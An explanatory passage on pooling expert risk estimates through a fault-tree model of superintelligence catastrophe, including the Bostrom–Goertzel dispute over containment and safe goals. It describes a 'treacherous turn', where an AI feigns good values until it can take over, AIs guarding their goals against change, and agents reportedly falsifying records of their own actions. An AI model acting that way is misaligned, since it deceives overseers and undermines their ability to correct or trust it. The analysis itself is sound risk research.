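Levy and colleagues asked participants for a single ranking that took into account the effect of persuasion, how often each kind of decision is made and the damage a bad one would do. Another approach is to estimate such factors separately. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to the events that would have to happen first. If every event is necessary, the probability of the disaster is the product of each event's probability given the events before it.

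Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for superintelligence. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, adapted it to a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, a co-author of the 2009 survey. Their version has six steps:

1. An AI that can improve itself into a superintelligence is possible.
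2. Somebody builds one, and it starts improving itself.
3. People fail to contain it.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It fails to give itself safe goals.
6. Nothing else, such as another AI, deters it from acting unsafely.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about steps 3, 4 and 5, so Baum and colleagues set the probabilities of the other three steps to 1. On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to have good values until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks a less intelligent AI couldn't keep up such a complicated lie and would reveal its bad values while people could still stop it. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

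Bostrom thinks it would be very hard to give an AI human values. Goertzel thinks it would be harder than teaching an AI most other things, but not extraordinarily hard. They also disagree about what would happen if people failed to give an AI human values. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might arrive at similar values, which people might or might not like.

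Baum and colleagues chose a probability to represent each man's position. They also decided how much weight to give each side of each argument.

| Step | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
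| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | | |

Averaging the estimates for each step with these weights and then multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. Equal weights give 26%. The two figures are close because Baum and colleagues favour Goertzel on two of the steps and Bostrom on the other.

Neither man supplied these numbers. Baum and colleagues say they made the estimates with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also think 25% is probably too high, because it assumes that someone will build a self-improving AI, which isn't certain. If the chance of someone building one were 30%, for example, the total would be about 8%.

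The model is more useful for showing where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's. Their estimates for containment differ by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 2.25 for whether people can give an AI safe goals and 1.9 for whether it would find safe goals by itself. On these figures, settling the argument about deception would hardly bring their totals closer. New evidence could change that. OpenAI's agents have since experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, the kind of deception Bostrom feared, but investigators found out, as Goertzel would expect.

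Averaging Bostrom's and Goertzel's final answers with equal weight gives 31%, whereas averaging their estimates at each step first gives 26%. Averaging the final answers assumes that one of them is right about everything. Averaging each step allows Bostrom to be right about containment and Goertzel about goals, and treats every such combination as equally likely. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether the three arguments share an underlying cause, such as how similar AI minds are to human ones.

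### Steps that depend on each other

Errors arise when experts judge each step in isolation and analysts multiply the answers as if the steps were independent. Suppose containment and safe goals each have a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both fail. But suppose there is an even chance of an AI race. With a race, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and without one, each has a 10% chance. The overall chance of failure is still 50% for each, but the chance that both fail is

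0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%

With three such safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is about 37%, but multiplying their individual failure probabilities gives 12.5%. Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of steps can therefore make a catastrophe look far less likely than it is if one cause, such as a race, could make several safeguards fail together.

Averaging the estimates for each step before multiplying them can also overstate the risk. Cutting an AI off from the internet and from most people makes it easier to contain, but Baum and colleagues point out that it might also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Suppose strict confinement gives a 30% chance that containment fails and an 80% chance that the AI's goals are unsafe, and loose confinement swaps those figures. Multiplying the two chances gives a 24% risk in both cases. An analyst who doesn't know which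 kind of confinement developers will choose, and so averages each step first, would get 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%.

This trade-off affects the choice of route. Bostrom has proposed a single international project whose scientists would work in physical isolation. Goertzel prefers an open project, because he thinks an AGI that interacts with many human minds is less likely to develop in undesirable ways. A fault tree that treated containment and goals as independent would leave out much of their disagreement.

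Koessler and Schuett think fault trees on their own may be too simple for AI catastrophes, which involve interactions between technical, economic and political events. They suggest that AGI companies also try cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how events affect one another's likelihood. This method directly addresses dependence between events, but it takes a lot of work. For six events, experts have to consider 30 possible effects of one event on another. Experts who struggle to estimate the chance of one unprecedented event may find it even harder to say how another would change it.

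### Reporting a pooled number

Whichever method researchers use, readers need enough information to check it and to try another. Beside any pooled number, a study should give:

- every individual answer, with names removed
- the main reasons, including those of people far from the middle
- the spread, such as the full range and the range of the middle half
- the sample, including whom the researchers invited, how they found them and how many replied
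- the exact question, with its definitions, time limit and any conditions.

Publishing all five experts' answers would take only a few lines. Readers could see that three of them answered 5% or below and one answered 70%, and could ask what that person knows or assumes that the others don't. But in a small field, colleagues may be able to identify experts from the reasons they give, and some experts will be less frank as a result. Researchers could publish the reasons separately from the numbers, but both would then be less informative.

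A minister who has to approve or reject a safety measure may still need one number, and the method used to combine expert estimates can change the decision. Suppose the measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a catastrophe would otherwise happen. It is worth the money if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. The five experts' mean of 19.6% is above that threshold, while their median of 5% and the 8.4% from the geometric mean of odds are below it.

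The minister's decision here depends on the rule used to combine the judgements, so an adviser who reports only the median has in effect made the decision. If every reasonable rule gave an answer above 10%, the minister could safely use one number. As it is, the minister would do better to ask which rule's assumption fits. Someone who thinks one of the five is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean and approve the measure.

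A single probability may also be the wrong number to ask for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. In Baum and colleagues' model, a measure that made containment failure a tenth less likely would reduce the total risk from 51% to 46% on Bostrom's figures and from 10% to 9% on Goertzel's. If the measure is worth taking for a reduction of one percentage point, both have reason to support it, and there is no need to pool their estimates first.
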